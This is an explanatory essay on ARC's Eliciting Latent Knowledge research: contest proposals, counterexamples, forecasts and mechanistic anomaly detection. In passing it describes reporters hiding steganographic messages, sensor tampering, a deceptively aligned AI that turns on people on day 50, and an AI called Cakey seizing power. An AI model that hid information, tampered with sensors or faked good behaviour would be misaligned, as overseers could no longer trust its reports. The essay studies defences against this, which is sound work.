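Undetectable tampering changes the direct translator's answers but not the human simulator's. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

The breaker's reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers. It picks a story that a person would consider consistent with the footage and answers as if that story were true. Its answers vary widely but have nothing to do with what happened. This counterexample needs only a simulator that uses less computation than the translator, which was already on the list, so ARC gave these proposals honorable mentions at most.

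The largest group of winning proposals rewarded informative answers instead of merely varied ones. They added a second AI that uses the reporter's answers for some task, usually guessing the predictor's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it works. The direct translator's answers should help, because they summarise what the predictor has concluded. Random stories should help much less if the second AI has limited computation, since working backwards from a story to the activations used to select it could be very hard.

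Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (2022), in *ELK contest submission*, built this dependence into the model. Their reporter turns observations into answers, and their predictor must forecast from those answers. A human simulator would discard much of what the AI knows beyond human understanding, so the forecasts should be worse in any training situation that requires such knowledge.

The first counterexample is steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. A reporter can encode information in its choice of synonyms and word order, or in its answers to questions where people are unsure of the truth. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions of this kind, and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. Honest answers carry about 470 bits, but a reporter that chooses its answers freely can send 1,000. The dishonest reporter is then more useful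 to the second AI than the honest one. ARC thought that such channels essentially always exist, so it did not count their existence as a new assumption.

Entrants repaired the proposal in two main ways. They limited answers to a few options, or reduced them to their meaning, so that phrasing could not carry a message. They also required answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter could not invent each one separately. With these changes, a hidden message has to be a complete and coherent story about the world, which might take an enormous amount of computation to compose.

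To defeat the repaired version, the breaker needs worlds in which some details can vary without affecting the rest of the story, such as, in an extreme case, what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can avoid questions that are obviously unrelated to the task, and *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts*, another entry, proposed training the model to return an uninformative response to irrelevant input. These measures exclude questions about the moon, but developers still need to ask about the vault. Wherever tampering is plausible, the footage leaves many facts open, including whether any tampering took place. The most efficient code may therefore use the answers that developers care about.

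ARC conceded that such a code might not be feasible in general, and awarded prizes because the reply needed a substantive further assumption about the world. Like the 2021 report's reply to consistency checks, this reply is a weak counterexample because it describes what a dishonest reporter would have to do but gives no procedure for doing it efficiently.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built something close to this family's central mechanism in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8. This score does not reward truth or even readability, and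 in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. They prevented this by first training both models on readable summaries. They saw no steganography in the later runs, but thought it likely with enough optimisation.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports a follow-up experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which those first summaries were deliberately false in one run. That run ended with a reconstruction score of 0.68, against 0.70 for an ordinary run, although only 0.7% of its claims about the input text were true. Even in the ordinary run, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the training for reconstruction. The false descriptions may have worked because they still quoted the last word of the text correctly, or because their errors varied with the text in a way that the second model could decode.

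So, as the breaker had argued, usefulness to another AI does not by itself produce true statements. But these experiments used neither questions with known answers nor the consistency requirements that earned the prizes, so they do not test the repaired proposals. The follow-up also judged claims by whether they fitted the input text, not whether they described the model's computation.

Another prizewinning strategy lets the predictor hand part of its work to an AI that reasons with human concepts. The predictor would seemingly have to describe the situation honestly in human terms to get useful help, but it could instead describe a fictional room containing a computer whose output will decide what happens next. The helper would then work out that output, which could be the result of any calculation the predictor needs, and the helper's picture of the world would have almost no connection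 to the vault.

Some entrants proposed the reverse, penalising reporters that would help a second AI predict what people believe. The breaker can respond by scrambling the human simulator so that it gives the same answers but nobody can extract anything useful from its workings. Cryptographers consider a very strong form of such scrambling plausible. Scrambling makes the simulator more complex, but the contest's rules allowed the gap in complexity between simulator and translator to be as large as the breaker liked, so this approach earned only honorable mentions.

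### Limiting what the reporter reads

The 2021 report had already proposed penalising a reporter for relying on late computation, which the human simulator depends on more than the direct translator does. Several entrants instead proposed penalising a reporter for the number of activations it reads, or for reading activations from which another model could reconstruct the footage.

If the reporter chooses which activations to read case by case, the old counterexample still applies almost unchanged, because predicting what people will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true. Developers could instead assign a fixed set of activations to each question. This fails if the predictor stores facts as a list of statements in its own language, in the order it detects them, because no fact then has a fixed place. Developers could also give random subsets of the activations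 to many reporters, hoping that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. But if simulation needs far fewer activations, almost every subset that allows translation may also allow simulation.

Compression is a more flexible version of the same idea. Another model condenses the predictor's state into a short code that can answer a large set of questions but can't reconstruct the footage. The breaker puts the human simulator inside the compressor, which calculates how probable a person would consider each combination of answers and uses the shortest possible code for those combinations. This code is shorter than any that would support direct translation, because it leaves out everything that means nothing to people. But the obvious way to build such a compressor requires listing every possible world, and ARC was not sure that a feasible shortcut exists. ARC counted the existence of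 a shortcut as a further pessimistic assumption, and expected a real compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed that a reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the robber raises a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth thefts almost identically, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine but safe in the tenth. Training could penalise such jumps when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

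This works only if similar internal states represent similar worlds. A predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences can reverse a fact by inserting the word "not", and the honest reporter (the direct translator) then has to change its answers abruptly. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation doesn't clearly help, because the world itself has abrupt changes. A slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that reliably favours the direct translator.

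Abram Demski suggested using the reporter to run hypothetical cases. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches one of the reporter's answers, say from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone". They would then rerun everything that depends on the changed values and ask further questions, and people would judge whether the new answers are consistent with each other. A direct translator should pass, because changing what it reads changes the predictor's representation of the vault.

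The breaker's reporter monitors one fixed part of the computation. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If the part has changed, the reporter decodes the change as a description of a hypothetical case and simulates a person answering questions about it. Changing the monitored part is easier than realistically changing the predictor's whole representation of the situation, so the search for the smallest change selects it, and all the answers then look plausible. Developers could rule this out if each answer depended on fixed variables in the predictor, but ARC had already rejected that assumption in the case of the predictor that stores facts in arbitrary places.

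### A sequence of reporters for a growing predictor

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes for proposals that start with a weak predictor. If the predictor is weak enough, direct translation may be the simplest way to answer questions. Developers could therefore train a series of increasingly powerful predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N with reporters R₁, R₂, …, R_N, and penalise how much each reporter differs from the one before it, instead of penalising the size of the last reporter.

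Some invented numbers show why this might work. Suppose that adapting the direct translator to the next predictor takes 20 units of complexity, while replacing it with a human simulator takes 100. After ten steps the translator has grown by 200 units, so a penalty on total size might favour the simulator. A penalty on each change would still favour the translator, because each adaptation takes only 20 units. ARC linked this to a common, optimistic view in machine learning that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates while becoming dishonest would take a large one.

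The breaker challenges the assumption that small updates are always enough. A predictor may have several fundamentally different ways to predict the world, which ARC called modes. In the Game of Life, one mode tracks individual cells. Another tracks gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and predicts how they move and collide. There may be no useful intermediate mode between the two.

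The predictor can still change smoothly, for example by averaging the forecasts of both modes and giving the new one a weight of 1%, then 2%, and so on. But the reporter needs a complete translator for the new mode before it can use any of the knowledge stored there. If that translator takes 300 units and a human simulator takes 100, the smaller update is to add the simulator for the new mode and keep the old translator for everything else. The resulting reporter is honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and imitates human answers about the rest, depending on how the predictor stores each fact. Tests on earlier predictors would not reveal this, since their reporters were honest.

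The builder can reasonably reply that a predictor with two modes may need to move between them, for instance by simulating most of the grid with gliders and switching to cells where it needs more detail. The predictor would then contain its own translator from gliders to cells, which a reporter that could already interpret cells could use. To block this, the breaker has to assume that, until the new mode replaces the old one, learning such a translator improves the forecasts less than putting the same resources directly into the new mode.

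ARC found this easy to assume because its hard cases already make translation more complex than either mode of prediction. The assumption is consistent, but it concerns what training would favor, and ARC did not derive it. It is also demanding, because the two modes must be useful enough to coexist for a while yet gain little from exchanging information. The proposal therefore fails in the worst case, but it remains unclear how often a real predictor would acquire a new mode without learning to translate between it and the old ones.

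### The remaining entries

The main families and a few smaller ideas covered about 90% of the submissions. One of the smaller ideas was to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that the reporter extrapolates to the truth. It might instead extrapolate to an evaluator who is only somewhat better than the last one and still misses some tampering. Developers could label each answer with the evaluator who gave it, but ARC worried that a label no real evaluator could have produced might lead to strange behaviour. The model that Harris and colleagues trained followed an unfamiliar evaluator label in most runs but not all, which suggests that the worry was reasonable but the failure is not inevitable.

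ARC had briefer objections to the others:

| Proposal | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Train in simulations where developers know the truth | Realistic simulations are very hard to build, and a reporter that is honest inside them may not be honest outside |
| Hide random parts of the input | A human simulator can make its best guess about what is missing |
| Reward answers that help a person predict the footage | The simulator's answers help more, because they describe a world that works as the person expects |
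| Keep the reporters that agree with each other | If training favours simulators, agreement favours them too |

### Exhausted ideas or costlier counterexamples?

The contest results could mean that researchers had nearly run out of ideas. ARC had already considered most of the approaches submitted, and said it had underestimated how much proposals would converge. If the 197 proposals mostly rediscovered the same few families of approaches, and each family has a counterexample, there may be few others left to find.

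But the entrants did not search independently. They had all read the same report and the same list of counterexamples, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had steered them away from better data and towards penalties on a model's internal structure. They also had only a few weeks. People who start from the same material and follow the same advice tend to reach the same ideas, even if many others exist. Several submissions did contain tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC.

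The other reading is that ELK proposals were becoming harder to break. In the 2021 report, a human simulator that took less computation than the translator defeated several strategies. By the end of the contest, the breaker also needed efficient codes hidden in coherent stories, low-compute shortcuts for ideal compression, or modes of prediction that never learn to communicate. The rules explain part of this trend, because ARC gave prizes only to proposals that forced a new counterexample. But new counterexamples didn't have to be less natural, and some of these rest on much less natural assumptions than the ones in the 2021 report.

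The second reading has somewhat better support, but it matters more for practice than for the worst case. Even an unlikely counterexample counts in the worst case, so the contest left ELK unsolved. A real system is less likely to have every awkward feature at once, and a combination of several strategies could fail only on a system that had all the features needed to defeat them together. Nobody showed that all these features can coexist. The rules invited entrants to argue that some of them cannot, which might have removed several counterexamples in one step, but none of the families of proposals that ARC published made that argument.

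## What odds did researchers give a worst-case solution in 2021 and 2022?

In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance that major progress would qualitatively change ARC's picture of the problem within a year. These were his own estimates, and he and his colleagues noted that they did not all share the same view. As a group, they were optimistic about significant progress by the end of 2022, which could mean getting closer to a solution or understanding clearly what makes the problem difficult.

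The weaker forecast, of significant progress, could come true even as a solution came to look less likely. If researchers spent a year discovering a deep obstacle, that would count as significant progress, but it would also be a reason to lower the 50% estimate for a solution.

### Why 50%?

ARC became more hopeful while writing the report. Its researchers first thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. By the end, several of their penalties seemed to do this in the simplest version of the problem.

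Penalties on computation time gave the translator an advantage. Even where they failed, a dishonest reporter might have to do some direct translation internally, which developers might be able to extract. Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors looked promising whenever the reporter was much less complex than the predictor, which ARC thought was typical. Nobody had produced a counterexample that isolated a fundamental difficulty, and researchers had not thoroughly explored some of the simplest approaches.

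Christiano and colleagues also expected their rapid incremental progress to continue, and thought that if they got stuck, the problem would look very different by then.

These are good reasons to think ARC was not stuck in 2021, but weaker reasons for odds as high as 50%. Every penalty still had a counterexample, and a group can invent and discard ideas quickly without getting closer to one that works.

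ARC's analysis also dealt mainly with ontology identification, which ARC thought might be 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%. Its researchers had only a rough idea of how to approach learned optimisation, the other large part. They said it was very hard to know whether this approach would work, or whether there were further hard cases, before they understood ontology identification better.

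If a worst-case solution has to handle both parts, each part must have at least a 50% chance for the overall chance to be 50%. For example, if ontology identification has a 70% chance, the other part must have about a 71% chance once ontology identification is solved. Christiano's estimate therefore relied partly on optimism about a problem that ARC had barely begun to study.

The 50% estimate was also bold because of what ARC thought a solution would make possible. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI called Cakey, which developers train to bake cakes that people rate as delicious. Once Cakey is capable enough, it seizes power and forces people to give every cake full marks. ARC hoped to avoid this by searching for instructions that would let people, with AI help, bake equally good cakes themselves. Those instructions might include a model of the world that nobody understands, so ELK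 would have to translate it into human terms. People could then use the translated model to score possible futures, and developers could train a safer AI on the scores.

ARC thought much of this plan's difficulty lay in ELK, so someone who gives the plan far less than a 50% chance must either give ELK lower odds or think ARC underestimated how hard the other steps are.

### What a probability can mean here

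A probability that a worst-case solution exists can only describe how confident a person is, given what they have worked out so far. Once the terms are exact, either some training strategy meets the standard or none does. Similarly, before computing a distant digit of π, someone might give a 50% chance that it is even.

But the question about ELK was not exact like the one about π, because it depended on what a model "knows", which ARC had not formally defined. Christiano's 50% therefore also had to reflect uncertainty about what researchers would eventually accept as a solution.

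A researcher can doubt every proposed strategy and still think a solution is fairly likely. For example, in an exchange beneath the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, one commenter suggested matching states in the human's model with states in the machine's model by comparing what each model predicts from them. States with no close match would trigger a warning. The commenter playing the breaker replied by describing a box that simulates the human's model and feeds the result to the camera. The tampered state then leads to exactly the observations a person would expect from the good state, so the two states match perfectly. The breaker doubted that approaches of this general kind could work in the worst case, but was "not at all confident".

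Only one strategy has to succeed. If 20 strategies each had an independent 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be about 46%. But the strategies are far from independent, because the same human simulator defeats many of them, so the overall chance at 3% each would be lower than 46%.

It is also hard to say how much a failed search should change the estimate. Suppose someone starts at 50% and thinks that, if a solution exists, a year of work has a 20% chance of finding it. A year without a solution should lower their estimate to about 44%. But suppose they also think that, if no solution exists, the same year of work has a 20% chance of proving that. Then a year that produces neither a solution nor a proof should leave their estimate at 50%.

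These odds apply only to a worst-case solution, and people could be much more optimistic that ordinary methods will be good enough in practice. According to Christiano and colleagues, people who generally expected alignment to work out seemed to hold one of two views. Some thought ELK would be easy even for arbitrarily intelligent systems, perhaps because models trained on easy questions would also answer harder ones honestly. Others thought ELK would become a problem only for superintelligent systems, and that weaker AI could help people reach a safer position first. Either view could be right even if a worst-case solution is impossible.

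### Would a solution generalise too far?

The most direct attempt at an impossibility argument came from outside ARC in February 2022. Flint and colleagues (2022), in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, supposed that somebody had solved the problem and looked for absurd consequences. Their solution is a method that takes a predictor and a finite set of labelled easy cases, and produces a reporter. They make three assumptions:

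- **Safety.** The reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may make the opposite mistake.
- **Generalisation.** The reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.
- **A supply of predictors.** However large the easy set becomes, developers can find a predictor whose internal values contain what such a reporter needs.

Safety and generalisation are each trivial to achieve alone, since a reporter could be safe by memorising the labelled cases and answering "no" to everything else, and could generalise by answering at random, which will produce a "yes" somewhere. If a reporter has both properties, any "yes" it gives in a new case must be right, so developers can add that case to the easy set. They can then train another predictor and reporter, and the new reporter must answer "yes" in at least one further case. Developers keep all the reporters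 and accept a "yes" from any of them, which is safe because no reporter answers "yes" wrongly.

This process can stop only when no cases remain outside the easy set. The developers would then have an oracle that answers every case correctly, despite starting with a small set of easy labels. Flint and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the process gets this far. Each round might add less than the one before, so coverage could level off well short of every case.

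They worry about the oracle because people revise their concepts in unfamiliar situations, and how they do so depends on what they value. In a reply to a comment, one of them gives the example of a surgical plan that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's body works perfectly, but it will starve because its biology is no longer compatible with any food on Earth. If someone asks only whether the dog is healthy, a plain "yes" would be disastrous. But a mirror-image diamond is still a good diamond. To treat the two cases differently, the oracle seems to need information about what people value in dogs and in diamonds. The labelled data contained only answers to objective questions, so it is unclear where that information could have come from.

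One could design the reporter to stop before it reaches strange cases, but Flint and colleagues reply that determining when to stop also requires knowledge of human values.

Flint and colleagues found no formal contradiction and say that their argument does not formally prove ELK impossible. The argument also depends heavily on their third assumption, which, as one commenter pointed out, becomes stronger as the range of cases grows. If that range includes cases in which the question has no clear meaning, there was already good reason to doubt that suitable predictors exist, so the assumption's odd consequences are unsurprising. If the range includes only clear cases, an oracle that answers all of them is much less mysterious.

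Another commenter asked why a reporter could not answer a few of the hard questions without leading to an oracle. One of the authors replied that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to drop the true answers, the generalisation or the safety guarantee, and that it is hard to drop any of these without also giving up on a solution. The commenter answered that not every case needs to have a true answer. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in the strange cases, and a system designed to keep the diamond safe could then choose plans where the answer is clearly "yes".

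A third commenter thought that the main concern in ELK is the many cases where people cannot see whether the diamond is there, but where it is perfectly clear what "there" means. The mirror-image dog example was the reply to this comment. The commenter granted that such cases may have no clear answer, but still expected a reporter to be able to recognise some new cases as safely covered by its training data, such as those that follow logically from it.

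ARC's narrower standard can handle the mirror-image dog. In the 2021 report's example of an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch, the reporter doesn't have to settle whether the result is really a strawberry, but it must not claim that the fruit came from a strawberry plant. People can likewise ask why the dog's body looks normal. The reason is that a machine rebuilt it, which is not the usual reason, so they could reject the plan without deciding whether the dog counts as healthy. They would also reject the harmless plan for the diamond, but that mistake is much less serious.

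The argument is therefore a problem mainly for a solution that promises to extend human concepts to every possible situation, and ARC had not asked for such a solution. A practical difficulty remains, because people still have to ask about the history of what they see and recognise an unusual answer.

### Can translation be harder than prediction?

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger tried to repair one of ARC's strategies. He was sceptical of time penalties in general but agreed with ARC that they were the most promising approach available. In March 2022 he and a co-author combined a time penalty with an improved version of the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors.

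They measured each model by the number of logic gates in its circuit. They also found that the human simulator can defeat ARC's original penalty more easily, by storing only the size of the real predictor and outputting nonsense for any smaller predictor. Any substitute predictor must then be at least as large as the real one, so the simulator appears to depend heavily on its predictor even though it has learned almost nothing about it.

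Their repair measures how hard it still is to specify the real predictor after learning that the reporter answers correctly when paired with it. Knowing only the predictor's size barely reduces that difficulty, so the trick gains nothing. Memorising the predictor gate by gate doesn't help either, because each gate the reporter checks makes the reporter one gate larger, which cancels the benefit.

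If c(X) is the number of gates in X, a plain penalty on circuit size prefers the direct translator when

c(translator) < c(simulator).

With the repair, the condition becomes

c(translator) < c(simulator) + c(the part of the predictor that does not model people).

As a made-up example, suppose the simulator needs 100 million gates and the non-human part of the predictor has 900 million. The plain penalty selects the translator only if the translator has fewer than 100 million gates, while the repaired penalty selects it if it has fewer than a billion.

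This considerably weakens the Game of Life counterexample. The rules of that world are short, but a circuit needs separate gates for every cell. A predictor with a short description can therefore still be a very large circuit, so the bonus for the translator is also large.

The repair fails if the translator is much larger than the predictor, and ARC was already focusing on hard cases where translating is more complex than predicting. A more sophisticated simulator might also identify the right predictor with a compact test instead of checking every gate. Hubinger and his co-author thought such a test would have to meet very demanding conditions, but they could not rule it out. Even with such a test, the translator would keep an advantage equal to the test's size.

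They also argued that their penalty solves the problem completely if the translator is smaller than the predictor. They assumed that a reporter's accuracy depends on how much computation goes into its inference. The translator can reuse the predictor's inference, while the simulator must do a comparable amount itself, which makes it larger.

This approach depends largely on whether interpreting a predictor's conclusions can be more complex than reaching them. A predictor that tracks only atoms can forecast the camera's output without grouping atoms into people or diamonds, so the translator has to do all of that grouping, even though one would normally expect interpretation to be the easier task. The proposal does not resolve this question, so it shows neither that ELK is solvable nor that it is impossible.

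Hubinger said he had no full solution. Earlier that month he had written that many additional penalties help the direct translator more than the human simulator, but none he had found worked unless combined with a preference for simplicity. If the translator can be arbitrarily more complex than the simulator, that preference eventually selects the simulator. He and his co-author also found none of the contest's approaches much more compelling than a penalty on circuit size. So by the end of March 2022, a researcher outside ARC agreed with ARC about the known strategies and was still looking for a better one.

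### How the one-year forecasts turned out

By December 2022 there was still no worst-case solution and no proof that one is impossible, so Christiano's 50% estimate could not yet be scored. In a later review beneath the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, the reviewer wrote that ELK was still an open problem, as far as they knew.

The major progress that Christiano had in mind in the 25% forecast probably did not happen within the year, though what counts as "major progress" is a matter of judgement. ARC's main news came at the end of the period, in November and December 2022, when Christiano and colleagues published a paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, and a series of posts about explaining a model's behaviour and detecting when it produces an output for an unusual reason. This changed ARC's work substantially but its view of the problem less, because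 the 2021 report had already suggested that the reasons why a reporter's answers are consistent might distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

One can score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Christiano's forecast scores about 0.06 if the major progress did not happen, and about 0.56 if the new approach counts as major progress. The score depends almost entirely on how one reads "major", and even if the wording were exact, a single forecast would be weak evidence of his judgement.

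The group's hope of significant progress fared better, but was only partly met. The contest had made several counterexamples more precise, and ARC could now describe a specific obstacle instead of a vague idea. Two of its December posts were titled *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* and *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* A "no" to either question might have given ARC the clear understanding it had hoped for of why the problem is hard, but both were still open at the end of 2022.

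## Why did ARC turn to detecting unusual reasons for a model's output?

By November 2022 ARC was working almost entirely on its favourite idea from 2021, examining the reasons for a reporter's consistency. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), in which developers first find the normal reason why the predictor forecasts that the diamond will appear safe. Each time the predictor makes this forecast for a new plan, they test whether the normal reason still applies, and reject the plan if it doesn't. The forecast can look ordinary even when the predictor arrives at it in an anomalous way.

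ARC's earlier penalties favoured the direct translator only when it was smaller, faster or more closely tied to the predictor than the human simulator was. In a comment on the November post, Christiano (2022) wrote that ARC had begun with simple options that didn't require solving philosophical problems, but had since given up on "the easy outs" and was trying to define what it means for something to happen for the typical reason. A test for unusual reasons doesn't depend on the relative size of the two reporters, but it does require a definition of a reason, and ARC didn't have an adequate one.

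ARC dropped penalties gradually. According to Christiano's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022), it first hoped that preferring the simplest explanation, as it had suggested in 2021, would exclude oddities such as tampering. Christiano thought this worked better than the other penalties, but not in every case.

### The normal reason

The plan starts from training cases in which the diamond appears safe because it really is safe. In these cases, the predictor forecasts a pattern too specific for a computation to produce by accident. Millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, several cameras show the same diamond from different angles, and the diamond hardly changes from one moment to the next.

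One explanation is that training rewarded accurate forecasts and real diamonds look like this. That is true but doesn't help, because it applies equally to a correct forecast of tampered footage. ARC wants an explanation that refers only to the inputs and the predictor's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which together fully determine the forecast.

The explanation will differ between predictors. A simple predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist. A more complex one might simulate physics, in which case the diamond looks stable because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that such a simulation produces stable diamonds, so it accepts a heuristic explanation, an argument that is weaker than a proof and open to revision.

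Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The footage doesn't change, but the normal explanation for it no longer applies, because that explanation relied on the atoms staying where they were. This is true even if the fake is a perfect replica. Atoms normally keep their arrangement because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. ARC suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and still have a diamond appear on camera for the normal reason. If somebody did, ARC thinks one could plausibly say that they hadn't stolen it.

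Christiano and colleagues had already described a good intuition for this in 2021. Someone who replaces a scene with a video could make it show almost anything, so it looks normal only if they work hard to make it so. That work is not part of the usual explanation for why a scene looks normal.

### Scoring an input by its least favourable explanation

A real predictor probably has many reasons for forecasting a safe diamond, and tampering may be one of them even if the developers prepare the training data carefully. The developers can't tell which reasons are bad, so under ARC's test they consider every set of reasons that might be the complete set of good ones, and trust a forecast only if each of those sets explains it.

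In the simplest case, N separate reasons account for the safe-looking forecasts in training, with shares p₁, p₂, …, p_N that add up to 1. The test then works as follows:

1. Choose a number ε that is larger than the total share of tampering and other bad reasons in training.
2. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if its shares add up to at least 1 − ε.
3. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, work out how much of that forecast each plausibly good set explains.
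4. Take the lowest of these amounts as the input's score, and reject the plan if the score is low.

This catches tampering because the set of all the good reasons is always plausibly good. The bad reasons have a total share below ε, so the shares of the good reasons add up to more than 1 − ε. The good reasons explain nothing about a forecast that depends entirely on tampering, so such a forecast scores 0. The developers don't need to know which set contains all the good reasons and no bad ones.

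Suppose the predictor has four reasons with the invented shares below, and the developers choose ε = 0.03. A plausibly good set must then have a total share of at least 0.97.

| Reason why the diamond appears safe | Share in training | Share left without this reason | Score of a new input that depends on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sits undisturbed in good light | 0.60 | 0.40, too low | 1 | Accepted |
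| It sits undisturbed in dim light | 0.37 | 0.63, too low | 1 | Accepted |
| A cleaner lifts it and puts it back | 0.01 | 0.99, high enough | 0 | Flagged |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.02 | 0.98, high enough | 0 | Flagged |

The test flags tampering, but it also flags the harmless cleaner. Changing ε can't fix this, because any value high enough to leave out tampering, with its share of 0.02, also leaves out the cleaner, with its share of 0.01. The developers need training data with less tampering. If they reduced its share to 0.001, they could set ε to 0.005, and the test would flag tampering but accept the cleaner.

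ARC considers false alarms of this kind mild and manageable. In the example, they would affect about one ordinary case in a hundred. But if the behaviour had a hundred equally common harmless reasons, each with a share of 0.01, the same ε would flag every input. ARC's own example has a billion reasons and an ε of one in a billion. To address this, ARC suggests making ε small enough, or asking the AI for a range of plans whose reasons occur about as often as they did in training.

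The test also needs a limit on how people may divide an explanation into parts. Suppose a moth lands on the camera during a new forecast, which never happened in training. Someone could split "the diamond sits undisturbed" into "it sits undisturbed with a moth on the camera" and "it sits undisturbed with no moth". The second part explains all the training data but not the new forecast, so the test would flag the forecast. Every input has some unusual detail, so without a limit the test would flag every input.

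Christiano hoped to prevent this by finding a single explanation and allowing only subsets of it. If that explanation doesn't involve moths, no part of it depends on their absence. This seems reasonable, but whether it works depends on what an explanation is made of. The reasons in real networks also won't form a neat list with separate shares. In 2022 ARC was optimistic about extending the test to messier explanations, but in 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had yet turned the basic idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

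### When the AI protects the diamond in a new way

A more serious false alarm occurs when the AI does something new and honest. Suppose nobody tries to rob the vault during training, but a robber arrives later and the AI keeps the diamond safe with a clever defence. The defence played no part in the training data, so a plausibly good set can leave it out, and the test then flags it just as it would flag tampering.

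This may be acceptable for another problem that ARC hoped to solve with the same test. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training only because it expects to gain from this later. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who worked on the plan with Christiano, described an AI that checks the date every day and turns against people on day 50. If training ends on day 40, the AI behaves perfectly throughout training. But any explanation of its good behaviour has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds and the test raises an alarm, even if nobody knows what the AI is about to do.

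The same logic would also raise an alarm the first time a harmless model sees the year 2024. Xu thinks people could tolerate such alarms as long as the world doesn't change much. If developers have a million clean training cases and new cases come from the same source, a reason that never occurred in training should turn up only about once in a million cases. People could inspect each new reason and add the harmless ones to an approved list.

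This solution doesn't work for ELK, because developers want honest answers about plans and situations unlike any in training. A commenter on the November post gave the example of a new cancer drug, which can't cure the patient for the normal reason because nothing has cured such patients before. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but need not remain healthy for the normal reason. Likewise, the AI should be free to protect the diamond in any way, as long as the camera shows the diamond because it is there.

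### Two sensors and the cause they share

With one sensor, ARC sees no way to tell where "the diamond is safe" enters the normal explanation, which covers everything from the absence of robbers to the image on the screen. A second sensor can help. Suppose the vault also has a pressure plate under the diamond. Whatever keeps the diamond safe, its presence affects both the camera and the plate, so the developers can look for the most recent cause that the two sensors share.

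Xu gives some simple numbers. If the diamond is there in half of the training cases, each sensor detects it half of the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would detect it in 25% of cases, but in fact they do so in 50%. In terms of covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together,

P(both) = P(camera) × P(plate) + Cov(camera, plate)

0.50 = 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.25.

The covariance of 0.25 needs an explanation, and in training the explanation is that the diamond is sometimes there and sometimes not.

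In the repaired test, the developers still consider sets of reasons that explain at least 1 − ε of the agreement between the two sensors in training, but a set must now also explain each sensor's reading on the new input separately. They then look for a set that meets both conditions but doesn't explain why the sensors agree on the new input. If they find one, they reject the plan.

Suppose the AI stops a robber by building a wall. A set can explain the camera's reading only if it includes the fact that the wall keeps the diamond safe, and it can explain the training data only if it includes the fact that a safe diamond affects both sensors. Together, these two facts explain why the sensors agree, so no set can meet the conditions and leave the agreement unexplained. The test therefore accepts the wall, even though nobody built one in training.

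Suppose the AI tampers with both sensors. A set of reasons can include "tampering makes the camera look right" and "tampering makes the plate look right", which explain the two readings. It can leave out "tampering makes the two readings agree", because this accounted for almost none of the agreement in training. The test therefore flags the plan.

This matters because tampering may be cheaper. In another of Xu's examples, an AI can flip five levers at a cost of $1 each. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the robber, while the fourth and fifth each switch on one sensor. An AI that searches for the cheapest way to switch on both sensors will spend $2 on tampering instead of $3 on the wall. The repaired test should reject the $2 plan, leaving the wall as the cheapest acceptable plan.

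The proposal works only if an explanation can account for two facts without automatically accounting for their combination. The obvious objection is that explaining both sensors' readings also explains why both look right, since the second follows logically from the first. Xu granted that the proposal sounds absurd when put this way. The covariance term makes such an explanation more plausible, because one can estimate how often each sensor detects the diamond and still be wrong about how often both do.

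Filan raised a harder problem. A capable AI that wants people to see a diamond will usually succeed, so "the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond" seems to explain both readings with a single cause. Xu answered that an explanation has to be more detailed and describe how the AI's action affected each sensor, but he admitted that he found this part confusing. The repair therefore depends heavily on how much detail an explanation must include. It looked plausible for the simple kinds of explanation ARC was studying, but in 2022 ARC had mostly put it aside until it had a better definition of explanation.

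### Finding a glider without knowing what it is

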